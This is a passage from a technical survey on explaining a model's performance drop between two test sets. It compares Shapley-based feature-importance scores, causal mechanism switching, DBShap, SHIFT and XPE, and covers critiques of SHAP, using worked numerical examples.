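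The calculation relies on a hypothetical group with B's schooling and A's pay rates. Its mean wage would be $20, which is $4 below A's and $5 above B's. The economist could equally have used a group with A's schooling and B's pay rates, whose mean wage would be $18. The gap would then split into −$6 for pay rates and −$3 for schooling. Both splits add up to the full gap, but they differ because the two changes interact.

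A model's loss can replace the wage. Feng and colleagues, for example, compare their own method with a version of the Oaxaca–Blinder terms for expected loss. But a linear regression often poorly describes how a model's loss depends on its inputs, so newer methods use the imaginary group without the regression.

### Switching mechanisms from A to B

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to any model and any number of changes. They measure performance by average loss, so a performance drop from A to B is a positive number equal to the rise in loss.

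The analyst begins with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that it directly influences. In the lender's case, suppose that age influences income and that both influence default. The joint distribution then has three factors:

P(age, income, default) = P(age) · P(income | age) · P(default | age, income)

Each factor is a mechanism, the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. The graph can include variables that the model doesn't use, because a change in them may still affect the loss.

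The second step is to switch mechanisms by taking some of the factors from test set B and the others from test set A, which gives a hybrid population. One hybrid might have B's distribution of ages, but A's distribution of incomes at each age and A's default rate at each age and income. Three mechanisms give eight combinations, but only two, all A and all B, are real. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the same approach to models that outline structures in medical images. One of its hybrids has the new hospital's annotation protocol but the old hospital's scanner settings.

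Next, the analyst estimates the model's loss in each hybrid. Because the hybrid populations don't exist, the analyst weights cases from A to represent them. This technique is called importance weighting, but it is unrelated to feature importance. Suppose that applicants over 60 make up 10 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B. To switch P(age) alone, the analyst gives each older applicant on A a weight of 3 and each younger one a weight of 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. If the average loss is 0.3 for older applicants and 0.1 for younger ones, the overall loss rises from 0.12 on A to 0.16 in the hybrid.

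For variables with many values, Zhang and colleagues obtain the weights from classifiers trained to tell cases on A from cases on B. If the two sets are equally large and a classifier puts the probability that a case comes from B at 0.75, the odds are 3 to 1 and the weight is 3. A mechanism with causes needs two classifiers:

weight for P(income | age) = odds of B given income and age ÷ odds of B given age alone

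Dividing by the second set of odds removes the part of the difference that is due to age. The analyst can switch several mechanisms at once by multiplying their weights, so at most 20 classifiers are needed to cover all 1,024 combinations in a graph with ten mechanisms.

The last step is to compute Shapley values with mechanisms, not features, as the players. The value of a set of mechanisms is the loss when those mechanisms come from B and the rest from A, minus the loss on A. A mechanism's Shapley value is its share of the rise in loss. Zhang and colleagues calculate the shares exactly when there are few mechanisms and approximate them when there are many. Their method requires a loss for each case, so in this form it doesn't apply to the AUC.

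### An unchanged mechanism receives zero

The shares sum to the whole rise in loss because, if no mechanism has switched, the population is A and the rise is zero by definition. The identity for importance scores, in contrast, includes a change in baseline that is not attributed to any feature.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a mechanism with the same distribution on A and B receives a share of zero, while differences in importance scores offer no comparable guarantee. Switching such a mechanism replaces a factor with an identical one, so the hybrid population and its loss stay the same whatever order the mechanisms are switched in. A mechanism also receives zero if it changed but the change never affects the loss.

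In the earlier example where the true coefficient of x2 fell from 3 to 1, mechanism switching attributes the whole rise of 4 in the mean squared error to P(Y | X) and none of it to the distributions of x1 and x2. This result doesn't indicate which feature's relation with the label changed, whereas the importance scores indicated that it was x2, because only the score of x2 changed.

The guarantee holds for exact weights, but weights from trained classifiers contain errors, and Zhang and colleagues report some variance in their estimates. In practice, the method may therefore attribute a small share of the drop to an unchanged mechanism.

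### One feature, two shifts

Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for a case in which both the inputs and the outcome relation change. There is one feature, X, with mean μ and variance s². The label is Y = θ·X + noise, and the frozen model predicts φ·X. From A to B, the mean of X and the slope θ both change. With squared error as the loss, the shares are

share of P(X) = ½·(μ_B² − μ_A²)·[(θ_B − φ)² + (θ_A − φ)²]

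share of P(Y | X) = [s² + ½·(μ_A² + μ_B²)]·[(θ_B − φ)² − (θ_A − φ)²]

Suppose X has a variance of 1 on both test sets, but its mean rises from 0 to 2. The true slope also rises, from 1 to 2, while the model's slope stays at 1. Apart from noise, the model makes no errors on A. When the true slope is 2, its error on each case is 2·X − X = X, so the loss rises by the average of X², which is the variance plus the square of the mean.

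| Inputs from | Outcome relation from | Error apart from noise | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | X, with mean 0 | 1 |
| B | B | X, with mean 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

If the inputs switch first, they add 0 to the drop and the outcome relation adds 5. If the outcome relation switches first, it adds 1 and the inputs add 4. Averaging over the two orders gives 2 for P(X) and 3 for P(Y | X), which matches the formulas.

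Importance scores can't separate the effect of the new inputs from the effect of the new slope, because there is only one feature to score. With minus the mean squared error as the metric, the XPER score of X rises from 2 to 4 and the baseline falls by 7, for a total performance change of −5. The model has become much worse even though its only feature has become more important, and neither the score nor the baseline separates the two effects.

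The formulas also depend on φ, the model's own slope, which distinguishes the method from its predecessors. *ShapShift* (2026) separates methods that explain shifts in data from those that explain the effects on a model's predictions and performance. An earlier causal method, by Budhathoki and others, belongs to the first group. It measures how far each mechanism has moved by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. If the noise has a variance of 1, the divergence is 2 for P(X) and 2.5 for P(Y | X), whatever the model. If the model's slope had been 2 from the start, it would have been wrong on A and right on B, and the loss would have fallen by 1. The formulas would then give P(X) a share of 2 and P(Y | X) a share of −3, whereas the share of P(Y | X) for the original model was 3.

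### The same drop with the arrow reversed

In another example, Zhang and colleagues compare two processes to show why they want a causal graph. In the first, the label Y causes the feature X, as when the severity of an infection determines a patient's fever. Y has a variance of 1, X equals Y plus noise with a variance of 1, and the mean of Y changes. In the second, X causes Y. X has a variance of 1, Y equals X plus noise with a variance of 1, and the mean of X changes.

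If a model predicts φ·X, its squared error rises by (1 − φ)²·(μ_B² − μ_A²) in both processes, where μ is the mean that changes. For example, if φ is ½ and the mean rises from 0 to 2, the error rises by 1. Yet the whole rise should be attributed to the mechanism for Y in the first process and to the mechanism for X in the second, because nothing else changed.

An analyst who didn't know the direction might hope to find it in the data. The difficulty is that any joint distribution factors both ways:

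P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

If the variables in the first process are normally distributed, its data on A also fit a description in which X comes first, with mean 0 and variance 2, and Y equals ½·X plus noise with variance ½. On B, the mean of X is 2, and Y equals 1 + ½·X plus the same kind of noise. An analyst who draws the arrow from X to Y finds that, from A to B, the mean of X rises by 2 and Y rises by 1 for any given X. The rise in X doesn't increase the loss of the model, ½·X, so the analyst attributes the entire rise of 1 in loss to the change in P(Y | X).

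| Assumed arrow | What changed | Who receives the rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| From Y to X (correct) | The mean of Y | P(Y) |
| From X to Y | The mean of X and the intercept of Y given X | P(Y given X) |

Both accounts fit the data perfectly. The first is that more severe infections are arriving, and the second is that the same fever now indicates a more severe infection. The second account is true as a description of the statistics, but it could lead the hospital to look for a change in how the illness causes fever when there was none. An analyst might prefer the first because it involves one change instead of two. That preference is reasonable if mechanisms rarely change together, but the two test sets can't confirm that assumption. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attributing the drop appropriately requires knowing how the data arise.

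### How much causal knowledge is needed

Critics reply that nobody has this knowledge. Decker and colleagues call the causal methods theoretically appealing but consider complete knowledge of the true process infeasible in practice. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the analyst observes every variable in the system. If unemployment rises and the lender doesn't record it, the method will correctly detect a change in P(default | age, income) but won't identify unemployment as the cause.

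Zhang and colleagues answer that their method needs only the graph's arrows, not the equations behind them. The number of distributions an analyst could compare grows exponentially with the number of features, and the graph narrows them to one per variable. If the graph is unknown, causal discovery algorithms can find a set of graphs compatible with the data, though often under strict assumptions. They argue that a wrong graph may still give reasonable attributions, but perhaps not minimal ones, so that more mechanisms than necessary receive a share. The fever example suggests that this understates the risk. Reversing the arrow still gave only one mechanism a share, as with the correct graph, but it was a different mechanism and would suggest a different remedy.

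A more practical option is a coarse graph in which all the features form a single node with an arrow to the label. This leaves only P(X) and P(Y | X) to switch. Zhang and colleagues treat image data this way. The analyst needs less knowledge but also learns less, and the split has a causal meaning only if the features come before the label.

DBShap, the method in *Explaining Drift using Shapley Values* (Edakunni, Tekriwal and Jain, 2024), starts from this two-way split. In the paper's toy case, a frozen model predicts 1 only if three binary features are all 1. This is the true rule at first, so the risk, here the error rate, is 0. Then the label becomes 1 whenever any feature is 1, and the input distribution also changes, bringing the risk to 0.78. The new rule alone would have raised the risk to 0.75, and the new inputs alone would have left it at 0. The outcome relation therefore adds 0.75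 or 0.78, depending on which change is made first, and the inputs add 0 or 0.03. Averaged over the two orders, the outcome relation contributes 0.765 and the inputs contribute 0.015.

To give each feature its own share, DBShap treats the features as independent and switches their individual distributions. Edakunni and colleagues warn that the results can be wrong if the data violate such approximations. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) gives an example of how much the independence assumption can miss. The model is f(x, y, z) = x·z + y + z, the three original cases are (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3), and the three new ones are (3, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1). Each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 once in both sets, so no individual distribution has changed, but the predictions go from 3, 8 and 15 to 9, 8 and 6 because the features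 now occur in different combinations. If the players are the individual distributions, each receives zero.

### Guessing the form of the change

Feng and colleagues don't require a full graph, but they still aim to attribute the drop to individual variables. The analyst only has to sort the features into two blocks: baseline variables W, such as demographics, and further variables Z, such as diagnosis codes. The method switches P(W), then P(Z | W), then P(Y | W, Z), always in this order, and records the change in loss at each step. These three changes sum to the total change in loss.

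Breaking down the second and third steps by variable is harder. Without a graph, the data do not determine what it would mean for one diagnosis to shift on its own, so Feng and colleagues have to hypothesise a form for such partial shifts. For the inputs, they assume that the chosen variables come first and take their distribution from B, and that the remaining variables depend on them as they did on A. For the outcome, they assume that the new risk depends on the old risk, the baseline variables and the chosen variables. For instance, a hospital might schedule more frequent follow-ups for heart failure patients who also have kidney failure, which would change the risk of readmission for that diagnosis in particular.

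A hypothetical shift could match the average rise in loss by accident. Feng and colleagues therefore judge it by how well it reproduces the pattern of changes across groups of patients:

value of a partial shift = 1 − average of (its change in loss − the actual change)² ÷ average of (the actual change)²

Suppose the loss rose by 0.10 in one group of patients and by 0.02 in another group of the same size. A partial shift that would produce rises of 0.08 and 0.02 has a value of 0.96. One that would produce a rise of 0.06 in both groups matches the average rise but has a value of only 0.69. Shapley values divide this explained variation among the variables. These shares don't sum to the drop, so a score of 0.4 for a diagnosis does not mean that the diagnosis caused 40 per cent of the drop. The method gives no breakdown for the baseline variables, but it provides confidence intervals, which the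 earlier point estimates lacked.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, which uses similar hypothetical shifts but tests whether they fit. It is motivated by the fact that a small average drop can hide a large drop in a subgroup. If a readmission model's accuracy falls from 85 per cent at one hospital to 83 per cent at another, the cause might be a fall of 20 percentage points among a tenth of the patients.

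The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest rise in loss that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether a covariate shift has raised the loss by more than that amount in any subgroup of at least that size, and does the same for an outcome shift. If it finds such a subgroup, it tests shifts in particular variables. The null hypothesis in these later tests is that the candidate shift explains the decline in every subgroup to within the chosen tolerance. Candidates that aren't rejected become possible explanations for a human expert to check. A test can also fail to reject a candidate because there are too few data, so a long list of remaining candidates may reflect a small test set. SHIFT doesn't divide the drop into shares.

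### Working without labels on B

All of these methods need labels for test set B, and those labels may not exist yet. A lender, for example, has to wait months or years to find out who defaults. Decker and colleagues avoid the wait with Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), which is not the same as XPER. XPE uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement, to match each case on B with its most likely counterpart on A. It then uses the counterpart's label for the case on B.

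XPE treats features as the players and gives each one either its value on B or the matched case's value on A, rather than hiding it. The Shapley values divide the estimated change in loss among the features. For the earlier model x1 + 3·x2, suppose a case on B has x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and its match on A has x1 = 2, x2 = 0 and a label of 2. The model predicts 5 for the case on B, so the estimated squared error is 9. Setting x2 back to 0 gives a prediction of 2 and an error of 0, so the change in x2 receives the entire 9.

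This is the right answer if a faulty sensor added 1 to the reading of x2. But if x2 really rose and the label rose with it to 5, the prediction was correct and XPE has explained an error that never happened. Decker and colleagues state that the shift must preserve labels, at least approximately, so XPE does not suit an outcome shift. If the label probabilities of matched cases differ by at most ε, and no loss exceeds 1, the estimated loss is within 2ε of the true one. They argue that some restriction is unavoidable without labels, and that theirs suits data-quality problems such as dirty lenses and failing hardware.

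| Method | What it assumes | Labels on B | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism switching | A correct causal graph with every variable observed | Needed | A share of the drop for each mechanism |
| DBShap | Independent features, for shares by feature | Needed | Shares for the outcome relation and for each feature's distribution |
| Hierarchical decomposition | Two ordered blocks of features and a form for partial shifts | Needed | Three shares of the drop, plus variable scores for the pattern of changes |
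| SHIFT | Minimum sizes for subgroups and declines, and candidate shifts to test | Needed | Evidence of a harmed subgroup and variables that may explain it |
| XPE | A shift that preserves labels | Not needed | A share of the estimated drop for each feature |

### Cases that only one test set contains

Importance weighting can give more weight to kinds of case that are rare in A, but it can't account for kinds that A doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume overlapping support, meaning that any value a mechanism can produce on B must also be possible on A. Kinds of case that are common in B but very rare in A are also a problem. If a type of applicant makes up 0.1 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B, its weight is 100. A test set of 1,000 cases would contain about one such applicant, and that one applicant's loss would represent a tenth of the hybrid population.

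*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) avoids this by comparing outcome relations only on a shared distribution of inputs that occur in both populations. The calculation first replaces A's inputs with the shared ones, then A's outcome relation with B's, and finally the shared inputs with B's. Suppose that half of A's applicants are young, with an average loss of 0.10, and half are middle-aged, with an average loss of 0.20. Half of B's applicants are middle-aged, with an average loss of 0.25, and half are old, with an average loss of 0.45.

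| Step | Average loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants on A | 0.15 | |
| Middle-aged applicants, outcome relation from A | 0.20 | +0.05 (inputs) |
| Middle-aged applicants, outcome relation from B | 0.25 | +0.05 (outcome relation) |
| All applicants on B | 0.35 | +0.10 (inputs) |

The steps sum to the total rise of 0.20, and each compares quantities available from the data. Because A contains no old applicants, there is no way to tell from these data whether old applicants default more often than they used to, so the decomposition counts the last step as a covariate shift by convention.

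### Dividing a joint effect

In the example with one feature and two shifts, the outcome relation received 5 if it switched last and 1 if it switched first. Feng and colleagues fix the order in advance, which is simple and easy to interpret but makes the split depend on the order chosen. Zhang and colleagues average over all orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes the same solution for the related task of explaining a change in a variable's mean.

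Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order but not the interaction that caused the problem. The new inputs alone raised the loss by 0, the new slope alone raised it by 1, and the two together raised it by 5. The remaining 4 units occur only when both changes are present, and the Shapley value assigns half of them to each. This split is fair in the sense that there is no reason to assign more of the 4 units to one change than to the other, but the shares don't predict how much a repair would reduce the loss. If the inputs went back to their old distribution and the new slope remained, the loss would fall by 4, although the share of P(X) is 2. If the old slope returned and the new inputs remained, it would fall by 5, although the share of P(Y | X) is 3. An analyst choosing between remedies needs the losses of the individual hybrids, which the method has to estimate anyway.

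## The view that Shapley scores cannot carry the explanation

Supporters of the two views above disagree about whether to divide a drop among features or among distributions, but both groups usually use the Shapley value to divide it. Sceptics doubt that the resulting scores explain much in either case. They mostly write about SHAP, which divides a single prediction among features, so not all of their objections apply to a drop in performance.

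Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make the general case against Shapley scores as explanations in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argue that the scores' mathematical properties don't match what people want from an importance measure, and that the scores don't supply some things people expect from an explanation.

### Mathematical objections

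One problem is that the scores depend on which features count as players. Suppose a lender's model uses age, monthly income and annual income, and the two income features carry the same information. Under the conditional removal rule, age alone improves performance by 12 units, either income feature alone does the same, and age and income together improve it by 18.

With all three features as players, age adds 12 in the third of the orders where it comes first and 6 in the rest, so its score is 8. Each income feature adds 12 when it comes first (a third of the orders), 6 when it comes between age and the other income feature (a sixth), and nothing otherwise, so it scores 5. We can rewrite the model as a function of age and one income feature, which it uses twice, without changing its predictions for real applicants. Age then adds 12 in half of the orders and 6 in the rest, so its score rises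 to 9 and income's total falls from 10 to 9.

Kumar and colleagues make the general argument for predictions, and the same arithmetic applies to performance. Using one list of features on both test sets makes the comparison consistent but doesn't show that the list is the right one. Dividing the drop among mechanisms instead of features has the same problem, because merging two mechanisms can change the share assigned to a third.

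The second problem is additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times its distance from its average, which is a sensible measure of its effect. But consider a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero:

f(x) = x1 · x2 · … · xd

Withholding any feature makes the expected prediction zero, because that feature's average, which is zero, is one of its factors. Only the full coalition has a nonzero value, so each feature scores f(x)/d, whatever the feature's own value.

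With two features, x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.1, the prediction is 1 and both scores are 0.5. The equal split is a reasonable way to show which features the prediction depends on, since replacing either with its average reduces the prediction to zero. But it is useless for deciding which feature to change, because adding 1 to x1 would raise the prediction to 1.1, while adding 1 to x2 would raise it to 11. Kumar and colleagues have this use in mind when they call the scores uninformative for non-additive models.

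### What people expect from an explanation

Kumar and colleagues draw on social science research finding that people explain an event by contrasting it with another that didn't happen. SHAP contrasts a prediction with the average prediction, which may not be a result that anyone expected or that any case could have. This objection is weaker for a drop in performance, because performance on test set A is an obvious contrast.

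People are also selective about which contrasts matter. In an example that Kumar and colleagues take from this research, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. People prefer the temperature as the explanation because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Suppose the game has a value of 1 when the conditions for long wings hold and 0 otherwise. For a long-winged beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are then 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranking agrees with the preferred explanation, but the scores don't show that the temperature was necessary and the mutations were interchangeable.

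People also can't tell from the scores what to do. Take the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2 and a SHAP score of 2, since the average prediction is 0. The positive score might encourage her to increase x, but her prediction is already at its maximum. Shares of a performance drop have a similar limitation, as the earlier example with two shifts showed.

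Kumar and colleagues also cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP results but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Another user study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. These studies tested explanations of predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations of a drop in performance.

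### Irrelevant features with high scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley scores with a logical definition of relevance. The definition uses sets of features whose values in a given case guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is irreducible if it no longer guarantees the prediction once any member is removed. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise.

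One of their small classifiers has three yes-or-no features. In the lender's case, suppose the model approves existing customers with a good record at the bank and new customers with a good external credit score. It rejects an existing customer with a bad record and a good external score. Her customer status and record guarantee the rejection, and no irreducible set includes the external score, so the external score is irrelevant.

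The value of a coalition is the proportion of approvals among applicants who match her on the visible features, with all eight combinations equally likely.

| Visible features | Proportion approved |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| customer status | 1/2 |
| record | 1/4 |
| external score | 3/4 |
| status and record | 0 |
| status and external score | 1/2 |
| record and external score | 1/2 |
| all three | 0 |

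The external score adds 1/4 if it comes first, which has weight 1/3, and 1/4 if it comes second, after the record, which has weight 1/6. It adds nothing in the other orders, so its Shapley value is 1/8. Customer status gets −1/4 and the record gets −3/8. The external score has a nonzero value because some coalitions do not fix her customer status, and her external score would have mattered if she had been a new customer.

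In this case the irrelevant feature has the smallest score. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a regression model in which the irrelevant feature has the larger score. The model predicts 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it predicts −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1. For the case x1 = x2 = 1, the value of x1 guarantees the prediction, so x2 is irrelevant. The coalition values are 3/4 with nothing visible, 1 with x1, 5/4 with x2 and 1 with both. So x1 adds 1/4 if it comes first and −1/4 if it comes second, for a score of 0, while x2 adds 1/2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for a score of 1/4.

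Huang and Marques-Silva checked how common such results are by going through all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables and all 16 cases of each:

| Finding in at least one case | Functions | Share of functions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 7,800 | 11.90% |
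| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 2,592 | 3.96% |

These percentages count a function even if only one of its 16 cases is affected. Irrelevant features outranked relevant ones in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 individual cases, or about 10 per cent. Most Boolean functions look nothing like a trained model, but Huang and Marques-Silva found the same problem in six models they trained on benchmark data, where it affected 3.1 to 59.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also proves that for every number of variables from four upwards, some function gives an irrelevant feature the largest absolute score.

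How damaging this is depends on what "irrelevant" means. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) calls a feature irrelevant if it never affects the model's output, and proves that such a feature always scores zero in its game, which uses a form of marginal removal. The external credit score is not irrelevant in that sense, because it decides every new customer's application. A defender can therefore say that the score of 1/8 correctly reflects how the model treats applicants in general, though critics can reply that the rejected applicant asked about her own case.

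### From one prediction to a test set

Huang and Marques-Silva's result concerns single predictions, not performance over a test set. In the lending example, suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally common in test set A and the model always predicts the label correctly. With squared error as the loss, the SAGE scores are 1/16 for customer status and 3/32 for each of the other two features. Each feature is relevant to the prediction for some applicants and contributes to performance, so the conflict with logical relevance disappears.

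The objection that an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score can return when the test set changes. Suppose that test set B contains only existing customers, half of them with good records and half with good external scores, independently of each other. The model is still always right, and the external score is irrelevant to every prediction. If the analyst keeps using A as the reference data, the external score gets a SAGE score of −1/32, as though it harmed performance. If the analyst uses B instead, the SAGE score is zero, because an applicant's hidden status can no longer be filled in as "new customer". The objection therefore also applies to performance for some choices of reference data, but the published counts don't show how often this happens.

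### Repairing the game

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva thought it unlikely that a different definition of the game could correct the scores and still be fast to compute for certain classifiers. A year later, Létoffé and colleagues blamed the problem on the game, not on the Shapley value, and proposed a new one:

v(S) = 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

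For the rejected applicant, the value is 1 only when both her status and her record are visible, so each of these features gets 1/2 and her external score feature gets 0. In general, a feature now scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. But the new scores are NP-hard to compute for some classes of classifier that have fast algorithms for ordinary SHAP.

The same researchers defend this position in a later overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a continuous model with the same flaw. They also compared nuSHAP, a tool that approximates the corrected scores, with SHAP on 11 data sets. Average agreement on the top-ranked features, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on the iris flower data. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong for the iris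 data. The disagreement counts against SHAP only if the logical definition of relevance is the right standard.

The overview quotes a defence of SHAP that acknowledges the method's limitations but points to its use in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity doesn't make a method rigorous.

The repaired scores don't explain a drop in performance. They sum to 1 for every case, whether the prediction is right or wrong, so their averages sum to 1 on both test sets and the changes in those averages sum to zero. An analyst could make the averages sum to the model's accuracy by setting the game to zero for misclassified cases, but every feature would then score zero on those cases, which are the ones she wants to understand.

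### Different changes, the same report

Another objection applies to any game, including one with mechanisms as players. With ten features, the game has 1,024 coalition values, and a Shapley report replaces them with ten scores and a baseline. Covert and colleagues describe the scores as the best additive approximation to the game. If the empty coalition has a value of zero, the scores are the numbers φ_i that minimise

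Σ over S of [ (d − 1) / ( C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ) ] · [ Σ_{i∈S} φ_i − v(S) ]²

The first bracket is the weight given to each coalition's error, where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The second is the error from replacing the coalition's actual value with the sum of its features' scores. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match those two exactly. With four features, it is 1/4 for coalitions of one or three features and 1/8 for pairs. Covert and colleagues prefer this fit to permutation importance and feature ablation because it covers every coalition. But the fit can still be poor, and readers can't tell from the scores how poor it is.

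Two versions of test set B show what Shapley scores can leave out. The frozen model is f = x1 + x2. In all three test sets, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the label has mean 0 and variance 10. The metric is minus the MSE, and the analyst averages predictions over the marginal distribution of any withheld features, so a withheld feature counts as 0. In test set A, the features are uncorrelated and each has a covariance of 1 with the label. In the first version of B, these covariances fall to 0.75. In the second, they stay at 1, but the correlation between the features rises to 0.5, so the model counts some of the same information twice.

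| | A | First version of B | Second version of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features visible | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| x1 visible | −9 | −9.5 | −9 |
| x2 visible | −9 | −9.5 | −9 |
| Both visible | −8 | −9 | −9 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The report is the same for both versions of B. Performance falls by 1, the baseline stays the same, and each feature accounts for half of the drop. But in the first difference game, each feature alone has lost 0.5 and the pair has lost 1. In the second, neither feature has lost anything alone, and the whole loss occurs when they appear together. Withholding x2 would lower the model's performance by 0.5 on the first version of B and would not change it on the second.

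Mechanism shares have the same limitation. In the earlier example with two shifts, the shares of 2 and 3 included an interaction of 4 units, but they would be the same if the shift in inputs alone raised the loss by 2, the shift in slope alone raised it by 3, and the two didn't interact.

### Replies from the defenders

The simplest defence of Shapley scores, that their sum is exact whatever the individual scores mean, does not justify the individual shares, because the alphabetical rule described earlier also gives an exact sum.

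A better answer to the compression objection is to report interactions separately. For two features, the interaction in the difference game w, after subtracting any change in baseline, is

w(both) − w(x1) − w(x2)

This is 0 for the first version of B and −1 for the second, so reporting one more number is enough to distinguish them. With more features, the analyst can define an interaction for every group, and the Shapley value divides each one equally among the group's members. Reporting every interaction would recover the whole game but would require as many numbers as there are coalitions. Reporting only the pairwise interactions, of which there are 45 for ten features, may be a workable compromise if larger groups matter little.

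Defenders of mechanism switching can also point out that its coalitions describe possible states of the world. A lender could have B's age distribution and A's default rate at each age, whereas marginal removal may produce applicants who could never exist. They can also use each hybrid to answer a contrastive question, such as what the loss would have been if only the ages had changed. This defence holds only if the causal graph is correct and the mechanisms can change separately. It justifies the individual hybrid losses more than the Shapley shares, which still average them.

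## Whether a feature's score can change when nothing about that feature has changed

An analyst who blames income for a drop because its importance score fell assumes that the score would have stayed the same if income had played no part. If a score can fall for reasons outside the feature, the changes in scores still add up to the drop, but a fallen score doesn't identify the cause. Mechanism switching always gives an unchanged mechanism a zero share of the drop, but importance scores don't guarantee this, and the running example shows several ways they can change even when the feature hasn't.

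In that example, nothing about x1 has changed if both test sets share its distribution, its coefficient in the true relation with the label, and its coefficient in the frozen model.

### What goes into a score

For the R² of a linear model, Hué and colleagues derive a closed form for the XPER score:

score of a feature = 2 · (its coefficient in the model) · (its covariance with the label) ÷ (variance of the label)

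Without the division, this is the earlier formula for minus the MSE. It holds even when the features are correlated, which is easiest to see with two features. Let b1 and b2 be the model's coefficients, let r be the covariance between x1 and x2, and let all means be zero. The MSE is then the variance of the label plus the variance of the prediction, minus twice their covariance.

Revealing x1 raises that covariance by b1 times the covariance of x1 with the label, whether x1 comes first or second. Its effect on the variance of the prediction depends on the order. The variance contains the term 2·b1·b2·r when neither feature is visible or both are, because both values then come from the same case. When only one is visible, the other value comes from an unrelated case and the term vanishes. Revealing x1 therefore removes the term if x1 comes first and restores it if x1 comes second, so the term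 cancels in the average over the two orders.

Now let the label follow y = β1·x1 + β2·x2 + noise. The covariance of x1 with the label is β1·var(x1) + β2·r, so

score of x1 in R² = 2·b1·[β1·var(x1) + β2·r] ÷ var(y)

Only b1, β1 and var(x1) in x1's score describe x1 itself. The score also depends on the other feature's true coefficient, the covariance between the features and the variance of the label, which includes the noise variance. Any of these can change while x1 stays the same.

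### Noisier labels

Suppose the noise variance rises from 10 to 30 on test set B and everything else stays the same. The label's variance then rises from 20 to 40.

| | R² on A | R² on B | Minus the MSE on A | Minus the MSE on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.50 | −0.25 | −30 | −50 |
| x1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 18 | 18 |
| Performance | 0.50 | 0.25 | −10 | −30 |

When performance is measured by R², both scores halve. Their combined fall is 0.50, twice the actual drop in performance, and a higher baseline offsets the excess. When performance is measured by negative MSE, neither score changes and the baseline accounts for the whole drop. An analyst who used R² would probably start by investigating x2, although the model's coefficients are still exactly right and retraining could not improve them.

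Both scores shrank by the same factor, but this is only a hint that the cause lies outside the features. If both true coefficients halved instead, to 0.5 and 1.5, both R² scores would fall by 20 per cent, and retraining would help. If the scores were measured in minus the MSE, they would halve when the coefficients halved but not change when the noise rose. Mechanism switching wouldn't separate the two cases, because both are changes in P(Y | X).

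A fixed baseline makes this problem worse. If a tenth of the labels in a balanced test set flip at random, an AUC of 0.80 falls to 0.74. The baseline stays at 0.5, so the feature scores have to fall by 0.06 in total, even though only the labels have changed.

### A new correlation between the features

Next, let the correlation between x1 and x2 go from 0 on test set A to −0.5 on test set B. Each feature keeps its own distribution and its true coefficient, and the noise variance is 10 again. The model still has the relation exactly right, so its mean squared error stays at 10. The XPER score of x1 nevertheless falls from 2 to −1, and that of x2 falls from 18 to 15. The coalitions show where the change comes from:

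| Visible features | Minus the MSE on A | Minus the MSE on B |
|---|---|---|
| none | −30 | −24 |
| x1 | −28 | −28 |
| x2 | −12 | −12 |
| x1 and x2 | −10 | −10 |

Only the value of the empty coalition has changed. Because the two features now partly offset each other, both the label and the prediction vary less, and the model makes smaller errors when both inputs are uninformative. Adding the first feature therefore reduces the error by 6 less than before. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each score falls by 3.

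Withholding x1 would raise the mean squared error from 10 to 12, as on test set A. So x1 does not harm the model here, even though its score is negative, which usually suggests that a feature is harmful.

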